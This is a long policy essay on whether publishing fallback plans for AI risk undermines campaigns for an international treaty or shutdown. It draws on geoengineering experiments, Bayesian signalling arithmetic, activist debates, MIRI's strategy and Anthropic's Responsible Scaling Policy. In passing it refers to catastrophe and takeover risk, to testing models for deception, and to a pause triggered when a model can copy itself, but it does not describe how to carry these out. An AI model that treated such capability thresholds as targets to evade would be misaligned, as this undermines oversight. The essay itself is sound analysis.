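Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, were the first to test with real money whether learning about geoengineering makes people do less to cut emissions. They gave each of 658 German adults €10 to keep or to spend on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone read a text about climate change, and 211 of them also read about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, including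 the risks. Those 211 bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 for people who had read only the basic text and 4.22 for people who had read a longer text about climate change.

Chance could explain differences of that size. After adjusting for age, education, attitudes and several other factors, Merk and colleagues concluded that learning about geoengineering raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets (p = 0.011). This increase should be treated with caution, partly because some of the adjustments use answers that people gave after reading the texts, which may have influenced those answers. Also, the result excludes almost half of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, mostly because they finished too quickly to have read the texts or answered "don't know" to an important question. The evidence that people did not cut back is firmer. Even participants who thought geoengineering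 would work bought no fewer offsets than the rest.

Merk and colleagues considered two explanations for the increase. People may have become more worried about climate change when they heard that scientists were considering something so drastic, or they may have disliked the idea of geoengineering and paid to make it less likely that anyone would need it. Among those who read about geoengineering, 42% said they were more alarmed than before and only 3% said they were less alarmed. But people whose level of alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so Merk and colleagues favour the second explanation.

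Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a larger experiment with 2,284 Americans. They thought earlier results conflicted partly because of the studies' design. Participants who can tell that a study is about climate change may give the answers they think the researchers want, and reading anything about the climate may change people's behaviour, whether or not it mentions geoengineering. So Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the climate text among texts on abortion and gene editing. One group read about geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism instead. Then everyone could donate up to 30 pence to charity, click on links to petitions and answer questions about policy.

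About 15% of each group gave to a climate charity and about 16% clicked on a climate petition. Support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.71 among those who had read about geoengineering and about 3.8 in the other two groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo calculated that they could rule out a change of more than about five percentage points in the share of people who donated to the climate charity. But a fall from 15% to 10% would mean losing a third of the donors, so the experiment could have missed effects that a campaign would notice.

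Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used Facebook advertisements to collect about 340,000 observations. They counted how often people "liked" the page of a large American environmental group, or signed up for its newsletter, after seeing an advertisement about either geoengineering or emission cuts. In the first of three experiments, 171,607 people saw an advertisement and 1.88% of them liked the page. Neither describing geoengineering as part of a "sensible" or "rational" climate policy nor calling it a "techno-fix" made a clear difference. The sample is very large, but liking a page takes almost no effort, and people can do it without doing anything about emissions.

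Other studies also found little sign that people relax. *Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020), a master's thesis, reports seven experiments with 1,985 participants in all. Reading a neutral description of geoengineering did not convincingly reduce people's sense of urgency about cutting emissions or their motivation to act. *In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021), a psychology journal article, addresses the same question. The survey experiment in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans were more likely to support a national carbon tax if they had first read about geoengineering. Merk and Wagner cite later laboratory work by Cherry and others as further evidence that the prospect of geoengineering can strengthen support for emission cuts.

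### When people do relax

The exceptions include a 2019 experiment by Raimi and three colleagues, cited by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, in which Americans who read about geoengineering became less supportive of emission cuts. When the text presented geoengineering as a major solution, people worried less about climate change and saw less need to cut emissions. Support also fell when the text presented it as a looming disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear makes people work harder. Support fell least when the text described it as one small part of the answer.

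In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, Yagnaraman (2024) found that reading about geoengineering did not change support for a carbon tax, even when the text stressed how little citizens would have to do. There was a clearer case of one policy displacing another in a third experiment, where support for a carbon tax fell after people considered a "nudge" towards green energy, a gentle prompt that leaves everyone free to choose. This repeated a result other researchers published in 2019.

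The difference may be due to how attractive the alternatives are. A nudge is cheap and harmless, so people can easily believe that it spares them the tax. Few people see spraying particles into the sky that way. If so, the geoengineering experiments mostly show how people respond to a fallback they dislike. A fallback that sounded painless could then do more damage, as one would expect from the economic model of effort.

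People may also respond to what they expect of others, which surveys of isolated individuals miss. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) studied this with a game about a climate disaster, in which some participants played citizens and others played policymakers. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that the citizens did not reduce their efforts when a geoengineering option was available, but the policymakers to some extent expected them to. Members of the public seem to share this suspicion. Merk and colleagues report that people in surveys and focus groups often say that others would use geoengineering as an excuse to carry on as before. The worry deserves some scepticism, because it is widespread but researchers have seen little of the behaviour it predicts. It can still do harm, since a policymaker who expects the public to reduce its efforts may keep quiet about a useful option or not ask for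 sacrifices.

### The silence about adaptation

In the 1990s, many environmentalists avoided talking about climate adaptation because doing so sounded like giving up on emission cuts. Adaptation means reducing the harm that a changing climate does, for example with sea walls or crops that survive drought. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness".

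In 2007 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr and three colleagues argued in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the silence about adaptation had done harm. Emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, so they could do little for people already exposed to floods and storms. The focus on emissions had also distracted governments from other causes of the damage. In the Philippines, for example, officials had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of one to three millimetres a year. They paid less attention to groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more and was the main reason floods were getting worse.

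Pielke and colleagues made a good case that avoiding the subject of adaptation left people less protected. Emissions grew throughout the 1990s despite this silence, but nobody knows how fast they would have grown without it, so the researchers could not show whether it helped limit them. Adaptation has since become an ordinary part of climate policy, and the 2015 Paris Agreement covers both adaptation and emission cuts, so open discussion of the fallback at least did not prevent an agreement on the main plan.

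The harm done by not discussing a fallback publicly depends on how long it takes to prepare and whether it is useful before the main plan has clearly failed. Sea walls take years to build and protect people from ordinary storms in the meantime. Some preparations for AI are similar, such as training inspectors for data centres, which a government could not do in the week after negotiations collapsed. Silence would do less harm if the plan were mostly a list of which precautions companies should drop first.

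### Firms and politicians with a reason to delay

Merk and colleagues point out that their experiment does not settle whether politicians or interest groups would use geoengineering as a reason to do less. An oil company could use it to persuade a minister that emission cuts can wait, or to give the minister a public justification for delaying them, even if nobody at the company felt reassured by geoengineering. An experiment that measures whether readers become complacent would not detect this.

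Researchers call it mitigation deterrence when the prospect of some technology delays emission cuts, whatever the people involved privately believe. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced its history in *Nature Climate Change* in 2020. Since the 1980s, governments have repeatedly changed the kind of climate target they set, from stabilising the climate to limiting the rise in temperature. McLaren and Markusson argued that over the same period governments relied on a series of promised technologies, from nuclear power to removing carbon from the air, which made it easier to put off cuts. With carbon removal, for instance, a modeller can meet a target in a model by having emissions fall slowly now and go below zero later, although the machines that would remove the carbon hardly exist.

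This history is plausible, but it cannot prove that the promises caused the delay. Governments had many other reasons to put off expensive policies, and those that wanted to wait might have found another excuse if nobody had mentioned carbon removal. Still, the history is about the people who make the decisions, and few of the experiments' participants do. It also shows how a fallback could do harm while it is still only an assumption, long before anyone builds it or the public hears of it.

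### What carries over to AI

The geoengineering experiments are a fair guide to how the public would respond to a frank and unappealing fallback plan for AI, and they suggest that it would probably not respond much. Few people will find Greenblatt's risk estimate for Plan D comforting. An AI company's announcement that its safety team has the risks under control would be more like the green-energy nudge, because nobody would have to do anything. It might reduce public support for a treaty more than a detailed plan that describes its own risks at length.

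Allies who have campaigned for years differ from experiment participants who unscramble sentences for an energy bar. Shin and Milkman suspect, but did not test, that making a backup plan does little to reduce people's desire for a goal they are sure they want. If they are right, committed campaigners could write fallbacks without losing much motivation, and the danger would be greater for people who were already unsure whether a treaty was worth pursuing. The risk may be greater with funders than with campaigners, because funders can move money from one plan to another even if nobody has lost motivation, and a ten-minute experiment could not detect that.

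Averages are also less informative when only a few people decide. If 2,000 people read about geoengineering and 20 of them lose interest in cutting emissions, climate policy doesn't change. But an AI treaty between the United States and China fails if either government loses interest. An experiment can show that most people are unmoved by a fallback without helping to predict how one president or chief executive will react. These few decision-makers also watch each other closely. If officials in Washington believe that a fallback has made Beijing less serious about a deal, they may become less serious themselves, even if they have misjudged Beijing as the policymakers in the climate game misjudged the citizens.

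The largest difference is who profits. None of the Germans who read about geoengineering could have made money from it. AI companies would earn a great deal from a fallback in which they keep developing AI, but more carefully, and this is close to what they already want to do. For them, the history of carbon removal is a better guide than the offset experiment, and it is more worrying.

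## Does talking about a fallback tell governments that the main plan is lost?

The geoengineering experiments tested whether people relax when they learn about a fallback. Officials may react to a fallback for a different reason. They can rarely judge for themselves whether an AI treaty is achievable, so they have to rely on what experts seem to believe.

### What a reader can infer

How much readers can learn about an author from a published fallback depends on who else would have published one. Suppose that 30% of authors think the main plan is lost and 90% of those authors publish a fallback, while 40% of authors who still have hope publish one. Out of every 100 authors, 27 have given up and published a fallback, and 28 have published one without giving up. A reader who knows only that an author published a fallback should put the chance that the author has given up at 27 in 55, or about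 49%.

If 85% of the hopeful authors published fallbacks, the same document would raise the reader's estimate only from 30% to 31%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The theorem also gives the estimate for an author who publishes nothing.

| Hopeful authors who publish a fallback | Chance the author has given up, after a fallback | Chance the author has given up, after silence |
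|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 85% | 31% | 22% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

The more common it is to publish fallback plans, the less a new one suggests defeat, just as an updated CV means little in an office where everyone updates theirs in January. The first authors to publish while still hopeful about the main plan look the most defeated, and each one who follows makes publishing a little safer for the rest. But this only reassures readers who know the practice is common. A specialist may know that careful people plan for several outcomes, while a minister's adviser who sees one such plan a year may not.

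Readers also tend to notice documents and overlook silences. In the first row of the table, someone who draws the right conclusion from both will estimate 49% when an author publishes a fallback and 7% when an author publishes nothing, which balances out at the correct 30%. Someone who reacts to published fallbacks but stays at 30% when an author publishes nothing will average 40.5%, and so will think the experts are more pessimistic than they are.

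A small change in an official's estimate can matter if it crosses a threshold. An official might, for example, open talks only if there is at least a 60% chance that a leading expert still believes in a treaty and will defend it in public. If the official's estimate of that chance falls from 70% to 51% after the expert publishes a fallback, the official does not open talks. If publishing fallbacks were normal, the estimate might fall only to 69%, and the talks would go ahead. Forecasts about treaties are unusual because the people who read them help decide whether they come true.

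Many officials seem to be nowhere near such a threshold. Alfour (2026), who devised a lobbying campaign for the group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most politicians have never heard of the danger of extinction from superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. Alfour thinks policy organisations worry too much about seeming respectable when the main obstacle is ignorance. An official who has never heard of the main plan can't conclude that it is lost. Other officials know about the plan and agree with it, but have no political reason to act. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, reports that a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could do nothing without public support, a problem that more hopeful experts would not have solved.

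### Giving up on a plan and never wanting it

A fallback plan can make readers wonder whether the author has given up on the main plan or never wanted it. For example, an AI company that publishes a plan for racing carefully may still think a treaty is possible but prefer to race.

Authors can reduce some of this uncertainty by saying whether they still support the main plan. Suppose that among the 55 authors who published fallbacks, 80% of the hopeful ones say they are still working for the main plan, as do 20% of those who have given up. The chance that an author has given up then falls from 49% to 19% if the statement is included, and rises to 79% if it is missing. So once most hopeful authors include the statement, readers will probably assume that a hopeful author who forgets it has given up.

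"I would prefer a treaty, but it isn't going to happen" shows that the author wants a treaty, but it also tells officials outright that the treaty is lost. An author who wants to avoid that message needs to give a probability or say what they are still doing to bring a treaty about. The AI Futures Project, for example, put the chance of a deal between the United States and China at 5 to 20%. Those are poor odds, but officials can weigh them against what a deal would be worth, which they can't do with "isn't going to happen".

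### Shutdown or controlled takeoff?

In 2025, campaigners argued at length over these messages while debating two plans that both need an international agreement. One was the global shutdown that Soares wants. The other was a "controlled takeoff", the kind of slowdown that Kokotajlo wants, in which development continues under supervision and AI systems do much of the safety research.

A shutdown and a controlled takeoff both begin with governments moving the most advanced chips to places where inspectors can watch them. Supporters of a shutdown pointed out that this step alone would be a huge political undertaking. Leaders who had agreed to it would already be taking AI far more seriously than leaders do now, and a ban might then be possible. The supporters were therefore puzzled that people dismissed a shutdown as impossible while campaigning for a controlled takeoff, which needs most of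 the same political will.

They also thought a shutdown might be easier to agree on, because "everyone stops" is a simple rule. A controlled takeoff requires an international body that can tell safer training runs from more dangerous ones, and companies would have strong reasons to try to influence it. Governments might end up with a controlled takeoff in name only, with officials who knew little about AI handing out permits as favours. A shutdown would avoid only some of these problems, because if it also covered research on new algorithms, somebody would have to decide which research counted.

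Supporters of a controlled takeoff mostly worried about how a shutdown would end. Over 30 years, the leaders who signed the agreement would die or be voted out, hidden data centres might become harder to find, and better algorithms would let people do more with fewer chips. If the ban then collapsed, the world could rush through the most dangerous stage without the safety research that stronger AI systems would have made possible. Some of these supporters had run war games in which such agreements often broke down. Others doubted that leaders would stop at all, since an elderly president who believes that superintelligence could cure ageing might accept a large risk to everyone for the chance of a longer life. Other campaigners replied that most people are horrified by the idea of gambling with the world, whatever they might gain.

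As the argument went on, one supporter of a shutdown came to see it as two or three steps beyond a complete controlled takeoff agreement, and an advocate of controlled takeoff conceded that it was not obviously easier to achieve than a shutdown. So even for advocates of controlled takeoff, it seems unwise to say flatly that a shutdown will never happen. If the two plans face nearly the same obstacles, an official who believes a shutdown is hopeless has good reason to think the same of controlled takeoff.

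### Are the two messages symmetrical?

A PauseAI volunteer who joined the debate asked people who thought a shutdown infeasible to say, every time they promoted something else, that they would prefer a shutdown if they thought it could happen. Otherwise, the volunteer argued, audiences would confuse them with people who oppose a shutdown because they want superintelligence soon.

The volunteer argued that hearing "shut it down" makes people who are content for AI to proceed with caution more cautious, while hearing "proceed with caution" makes people who want a shutdown less cautious. The volunteer also argued that a failed shutdown campaign would be less serious, because it would leave the world with one of the other plans, whereas people may die if the other plans fail. A government that meant only to be careful but ended up with a shutdown would at least have gained some time.

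A numerical example illustrates the claim about listeners. Suppose views range from 0, for no limits on AI, to 10, for a ban, and each listener moves a quarter of the way towards the message they hear. "Proceed with caution", at 6, moves a listener at 2 up to 3, but moves a listener at 10 down to 9. "Shut it down", at 10, moves the first listener to 4 and leaves the second at 10. On these assumptions, "Shut it down" always produces more caution than "Proceed with caution".

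The most doubtful assumption is that everyone listens. If four-fifths of the people at 2 dismiss a call for a ban as absurd, it moves the group by only 0.4 points on average, while the moderate message moves them by a full point. The moderate message does better with this group whenever more than half of them dismiss the call for a ban. The asymmetry argument is therefore strongest for audiences that are already worried. That may describe much of the public, since about 51% of people in one American survey from 2023 supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. That description is less likely to fit the people who run AI companies.

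The claim about failure depends on how a shutdown would end. A shutdown that collapsed after two years into a scramble to catch up might be worse than steady supervision. Someone who expects that outcome could reasonably deny that an accidental shutdown would be a gain.

The volunteer also described meeting a former MIRI researcher while handing out flyers. The researcher was very worried about extinction but declined to sign the group's petition, saying that a shutdown wasn't feasible. The volunteer couldn't see why feasibility should settle the matter. The confusion is understandable, because a petition records what people want, not what they expect to happen. Officials also count signatures when judging feasibility, so if everyone who wanted a shutdown but thought it hopeless refused to sign, a shutdown would look less popular than it was. Still, the researcher may have taken a signature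 to mean "this is what governments should work on now", and someone who wanted governments to work on something else could honestly decline.

At least one person who thought a shutdown very unlikely agreed to the volunteer's request immediately, because it takes only a moment to say that a wise world would stop and then explain what you are doing in the actual world.

### Why ask for less?

Some people who take the danger seriously think campaigning for a pause is bad politics, and they draw a comparison with housing. The most effective opponents of new building in Britain belong to the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not to a group called "Pause Housebuilding". Since the 1940s they have helped create a planning system in which developers must satisfy so many reasonable-sounding conditions that they build much less. AI campaigners could likewise demand safety audits, public risk reports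 and compensation for people who lose their jobs. Companies that could not meet these conditions could not release their systems.

Public opinion gives this some support. In the 2023 survey, 70% of people wanted AI regulated in the way that the US government regulates medicines, while 51% supported a pause. But opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power have had considerable success while saying plainly what they were against. The housing comparison also raises a problem of trust. Someone who asks for audits in the hope that nobody will pass them, rather than because they want audits, is hiding the main plan and will have trouble once officials notice.

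A conditional pause avoids that problem by stating when AI development would have to stop. For example, a developer might have to pause once its system could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to other computers, with 80% reliability, and could resume only after showing that it had the danger under control. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies would not have to give up anything they already do. The pause would also come later, when researchers had stronger systems to study and, with luck, clearer evidence to persuade governments to maintain the pause.

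A conditional pause is harder to explain than an unconditional one. Its advocates reckon that a public campaign can get across about five words, and "pause AI" takes only two. Companies could also look for ways round the tests. But a conditional pause sends a better signal than most fallbacks because it doesn't suggest that stopping is a lost cause. It sets a trigger for stopping, so an official who supports it has already accepted that development must end in some circumstances.

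People inside AI companies have a more practical reason to want a modest request. An engineer who tells the chief executive to shut everything down will probably be refused and have nothing further to suggest. The same engineer might get the company to test for signs of deception before each release, or to delay a training run by a month. One researcher who proposed a list of such measures said it was good to have something concrete and achievable to fight for. The researcher would have welcomed a government shutdown if there had been broad and lasting political will for it, but thought the United States was very far from that. The lower rungs of Greenblatt's ladder are based on the same practical reasoning.

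Whether modest requests harm the main plan probably depends on who hears them. A chief executive who agrees to a month's delay would not otherwise have supported a treaty. But a senator who is considering a treaty may well settle for testing if respected researchers say that testing is the sensible thing to ask for.

### Is it dishonest to ask for less than one thinks necessary?

In 2023 two campaigners for a halt made a much harsher accusation, that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would already have stopped, yet publicly promoted safety frameworks under which companies could carry on. They called this lying, because it predictably led the public to believe something false, and they thought the motive was influence. They said it made their own case harder to make, because when they asked politicians for a halt, they were told that most experts disagreed and that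 there was an acceptable way to continue. They also complained that companies could now present a halt as the extreme option and safety frameworks as the sensible middle.

Their complaint fits the Bayesian example. If most of the experts who want a halt keep quiet, a politician who counts public statements will conclude that few experts want one. Speaking out will then make the next expert look more eccentric, which gives them more reason to stay silent.

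Several people replied that the accusation misdescribed them. One thought that well-designed safety frameworks could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator made them compulsory, so promoting them concealed nothing. Another said they would press a button that stopped all progress towards human-level AI for 50 years, but saw no great need for everyone to announce such views. They did not think a general pause would make good policy, and feared that pushing scientists to endorse one would do as much harm as pushing climate scientists to endorse an end to economic growth.

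Others objected to the definition of lying. Everybody leaves most of what they believe unsaid, and someone who doesn't mention taking iron tablets hasn't deceived anyone. On this view, a policy adviser who talks to a senator about a real worry over biological weapons isn't lying by leaving out a greater worry about AI takeover, but would be lying if they played down the takeover risk when the senator asked about it directly. The distinction is fair but incomplete, because senators can't ask about dangers they have never heard of, and telling them is part of an adviser's job.

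Advisers have a reason to hold back beyond their own careers, which is that a clumsy advocate in Washington can discredit an idea for everyone. Congressional staff who have sat through one naive presentation may dismiss the same proposal when a serious organisation brings it six months later. Established groups therefore press newcomers to keep to ideas that officials already find respectable. Each group may be right about the risk to its own reputation, but if they all do this, nobody widens the range of ideas that officials find respectable.

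Another objection to strategic moderation is that nobody knows how to move this range of respectable opinion, often called the Overton window. To move it on purpose, an advocate would have to predict how allies, opponents and journalists will react to a statement and to each other's reactions. People who worried about AI spent years choosing mild language to build credibility. Then ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and within months well-known scientists were talking openly about extinction. The years of caution may have helped make this possible, but they did not prepare the cautious advocates to speak plainly when the public began to listen.

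That objection also weakens some of the arguments for bluntness. The claim that "proceed with caution" makes listeners less careful is also a confident prediction about how an audience will react. If such predictions are unreliable, the best approach is probably to state both what one would ideally like and what one is asking for now, which several people on both sides of the 2023 quarrel were willing to accept. An official then hears both, and the speaker doesn't have to predict how the public will react.

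### "Death With Dignity"

The best-known public statement of despair about AI is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published on 1 April 2022. It announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

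He then defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Despite the title, someone who accepts this measure has as much reason to work when survival looks nearly hopeless as when the odds look even. Yudkowsky also told readers not to cheer themselves up with plans that depended on unlikely assumptions, and not to raise money by exaggerating how much hope there was. He argued that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they lose the ability to work together.

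Readers reacted very differently. One of the most popular replies rejected the attitude as giving up. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the framing "demotivating and depressing" even if Yudkowsky was right about the odds, and preferred "play to your outs", which card players use to mean making the most of whatever cards could still win the game. One reader was in tears. Another said that the essay, along with some discouraging research, had finally persuaded them to work on alignment, since they could no longer leave it to the experts. Signalling despair can evidently make people work harder as well as give up, though commenters on a specialist forum are a small and unusual sample.

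Many readers also wrongly concluded that MIRI had given up. A staff member explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was sincere. MIRI was still funding research, and its staff did not all share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey the year before, the five MIRI researchers who answered had put the chance of catastrophe at between 66% and 98%. All five were very worried, but the most optimistic thought survival far more likely than the most pessimistic did. Readers had mistaken one author's mood for the organisation's view, and officials could make the same mistake with a fallback plan.

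MIRI's public message then changed. In January, MIRI (2024) explained in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that since 2023 its first priority had been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost more hope in a technical solution, but politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At one US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

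The main plan that Yudkowsky had declared lost was technical research, and losing hope in it became an argument for a treaty. Telling governments that we don't know how to make AI safe gives them a reason to stop its development, but telling them that they will never agree to stop gives them a reason not to try. Writers who are pessimistic about AI should make clear which claim they are making.

The Senate still took an interest the year after the essay came out, but that is weak evidence that despair is harmless. Few senators are likely to have read the essay, and the release of ChatGPT influenced them far more than anything MIRI wrote.

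In May, MIRI (2024) published a *Communications Strategy* that gave its objective as "Shut it Down". Several people had advised MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window. The staff refused, partly because other organisations were already being diplomatic, and partly because they thought only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones they wanted. They wrote that many people in those other organisations agreed with them in private but said something weaker in public.

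Yet the same document that argues for a shutdown also contains a fallback. In it, MIRI asks governments and AI companies for an "off-switch", meaning the international rules, controls on computing power and rehearsed procedures that would let them halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to. The strategy update had called this the best goal if there wasn't enough political will for a ban. A government that built the off-switch would already have much of what a shutdown requires, so asking for it hardly suggests that a shutdown is lost. A plan for how one company should use a nine-month lead is different. Progress on it doesn't bring a treaty closer, so readers have more reason to see it as a substitute.

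### Do extreme demands help moderate ones?

MIRI's approach would also help people with more modest aims if a loud demand for a shutdown made a controlled takeoff sound reasonable. Researchers who study protest call this a positive radical flank effect and have found some evidence for it. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block the M25 motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose. The surveys also showed signs that opinion was polarising, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes for either change.

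Experiments can exclude them but are less realistic. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes one in which 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about a protest over animal products at a fictional university. The protesters were peaceful, violent, or mostly peaceful with a radical minority. The radical minority increased support for the moderates. In a follow-up experiment, it mainly reduced support for the radicals, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly. Radical tactics can also damage a whole movement. In another experiment, people's average identification with a movement fell from 2.70 when its tactics were moderate to 2.48 when they were extreme and 2.28 when they were even more extreme.

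These studies are all about tactics, whereas politely asking for a shutdown is an extreme demand made by moderate means. The evidence on extreme demands is mainly anecdotal and points in both directions. The protest group Extinction Rebellion called for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and some people credit it with making the government's 2050 target seem moderate. But many other pressures pushed the government the same way, so it is hard to tell how much the group contributed. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police", partly hoping to make smaller reforms look reasonable. Republicans associated the slogan with Democrats who had never supported it and who then spent two years trying to distance themselves from it. Polls found it unpopular even among Black voters who favoured many of the reforms.

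One difference is that a government that rejected net zero by 2025 could still offer net zero by 2050, whereas opponents could use the phrase "Defund the Police" against any reform. A demand to shut down AI could have either effect. Governments could offer a slowdown as the moderate version, or companies could describe every safety law as a first step towards a ban.

Moderates can influence which of these happens, and they have a reason to distance themselves from more radical allies. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists won more public support when they actively did so. If the same is true of demands, a researcher who promotes a controlled takeoff would win more support by calling a shutdown extreme, which is the opposite of what the PauseAI volunteer asked for. Admitting to a preference for a shutdown would then lose the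 researcher some support, but that loss would make the admission more convincing, because someone who secretly wanted to race would have little reason to accept it.

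## Do published fallbacks make racing respectable?

Critics of published fallbacks also fear that AI companies will cite them to justify racing. Company safety frameworks are a good test of this fear because several contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The main plan is for every company to be careful, and the clause is a fallback in case some aren't. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, so readers can follow how its fallback changed.

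### From a promise to a recommendation

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI systems into safety levels, loosely modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable systems needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build a more dangerous system before it had the matching safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

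In a policy footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

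A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contained a much broader exception, which covered ordinary competitors as well as rogue states. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge how large the overall risk was, including its own share, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

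The first policy had ruled out this reasoning, which can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose one careless developer creates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and each further developer that drops its safeguards adds one percentage point. If ten more drop theirs, the risk reaches 15%, and two-thirds of it comes from developers that could each truthfully call their own share small.

Despite the footnote, the main text of the second version still committed Anthropic to pause training if its security was not good enough for the model it was building. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now publishes one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

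The lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require Security Level 4, a demanding standard devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research on security, detailed logs of its AI development and regular tests of how its models behave. These steps are useful, but a company could complete them all and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

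In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not remove any safeguards already in place.

### What Anthropic promises about competitors

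Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on competitors that covers three situations, two of which involve a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

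| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it has caught up |
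| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix contains no promise for the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But any company is free to pause, and rivals can't plan around a pause that may never happen.

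The first promise resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company uses up its lead to work on safety. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. The second promise requires every relevant competitor to be careful. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41%. Anthropic also has to know that they have met it, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

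Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, sees these promises as a way to signal good intentions, not as a robust solution to the problem of competition. He thinks that as written they can do little good or harm. He was reluctant to promise more because a company can rarely see its rivals' safeguards or the models they use only internally. A promise to pause unless rivals proved themselves careful might commit Anthropic to a sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

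The policy does make it more awkward for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are. If it concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is relatively small, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that affected the decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and an outside trust that helps oversee the company have to approve the report.

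### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 and again in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It had therefore rewritten the policy without ever needing the exception it gave itself in 2024.

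The second argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty about danger. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could have forced it to stop developing AI, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted its staff to be able to call a model dangerous without shutting down the business.

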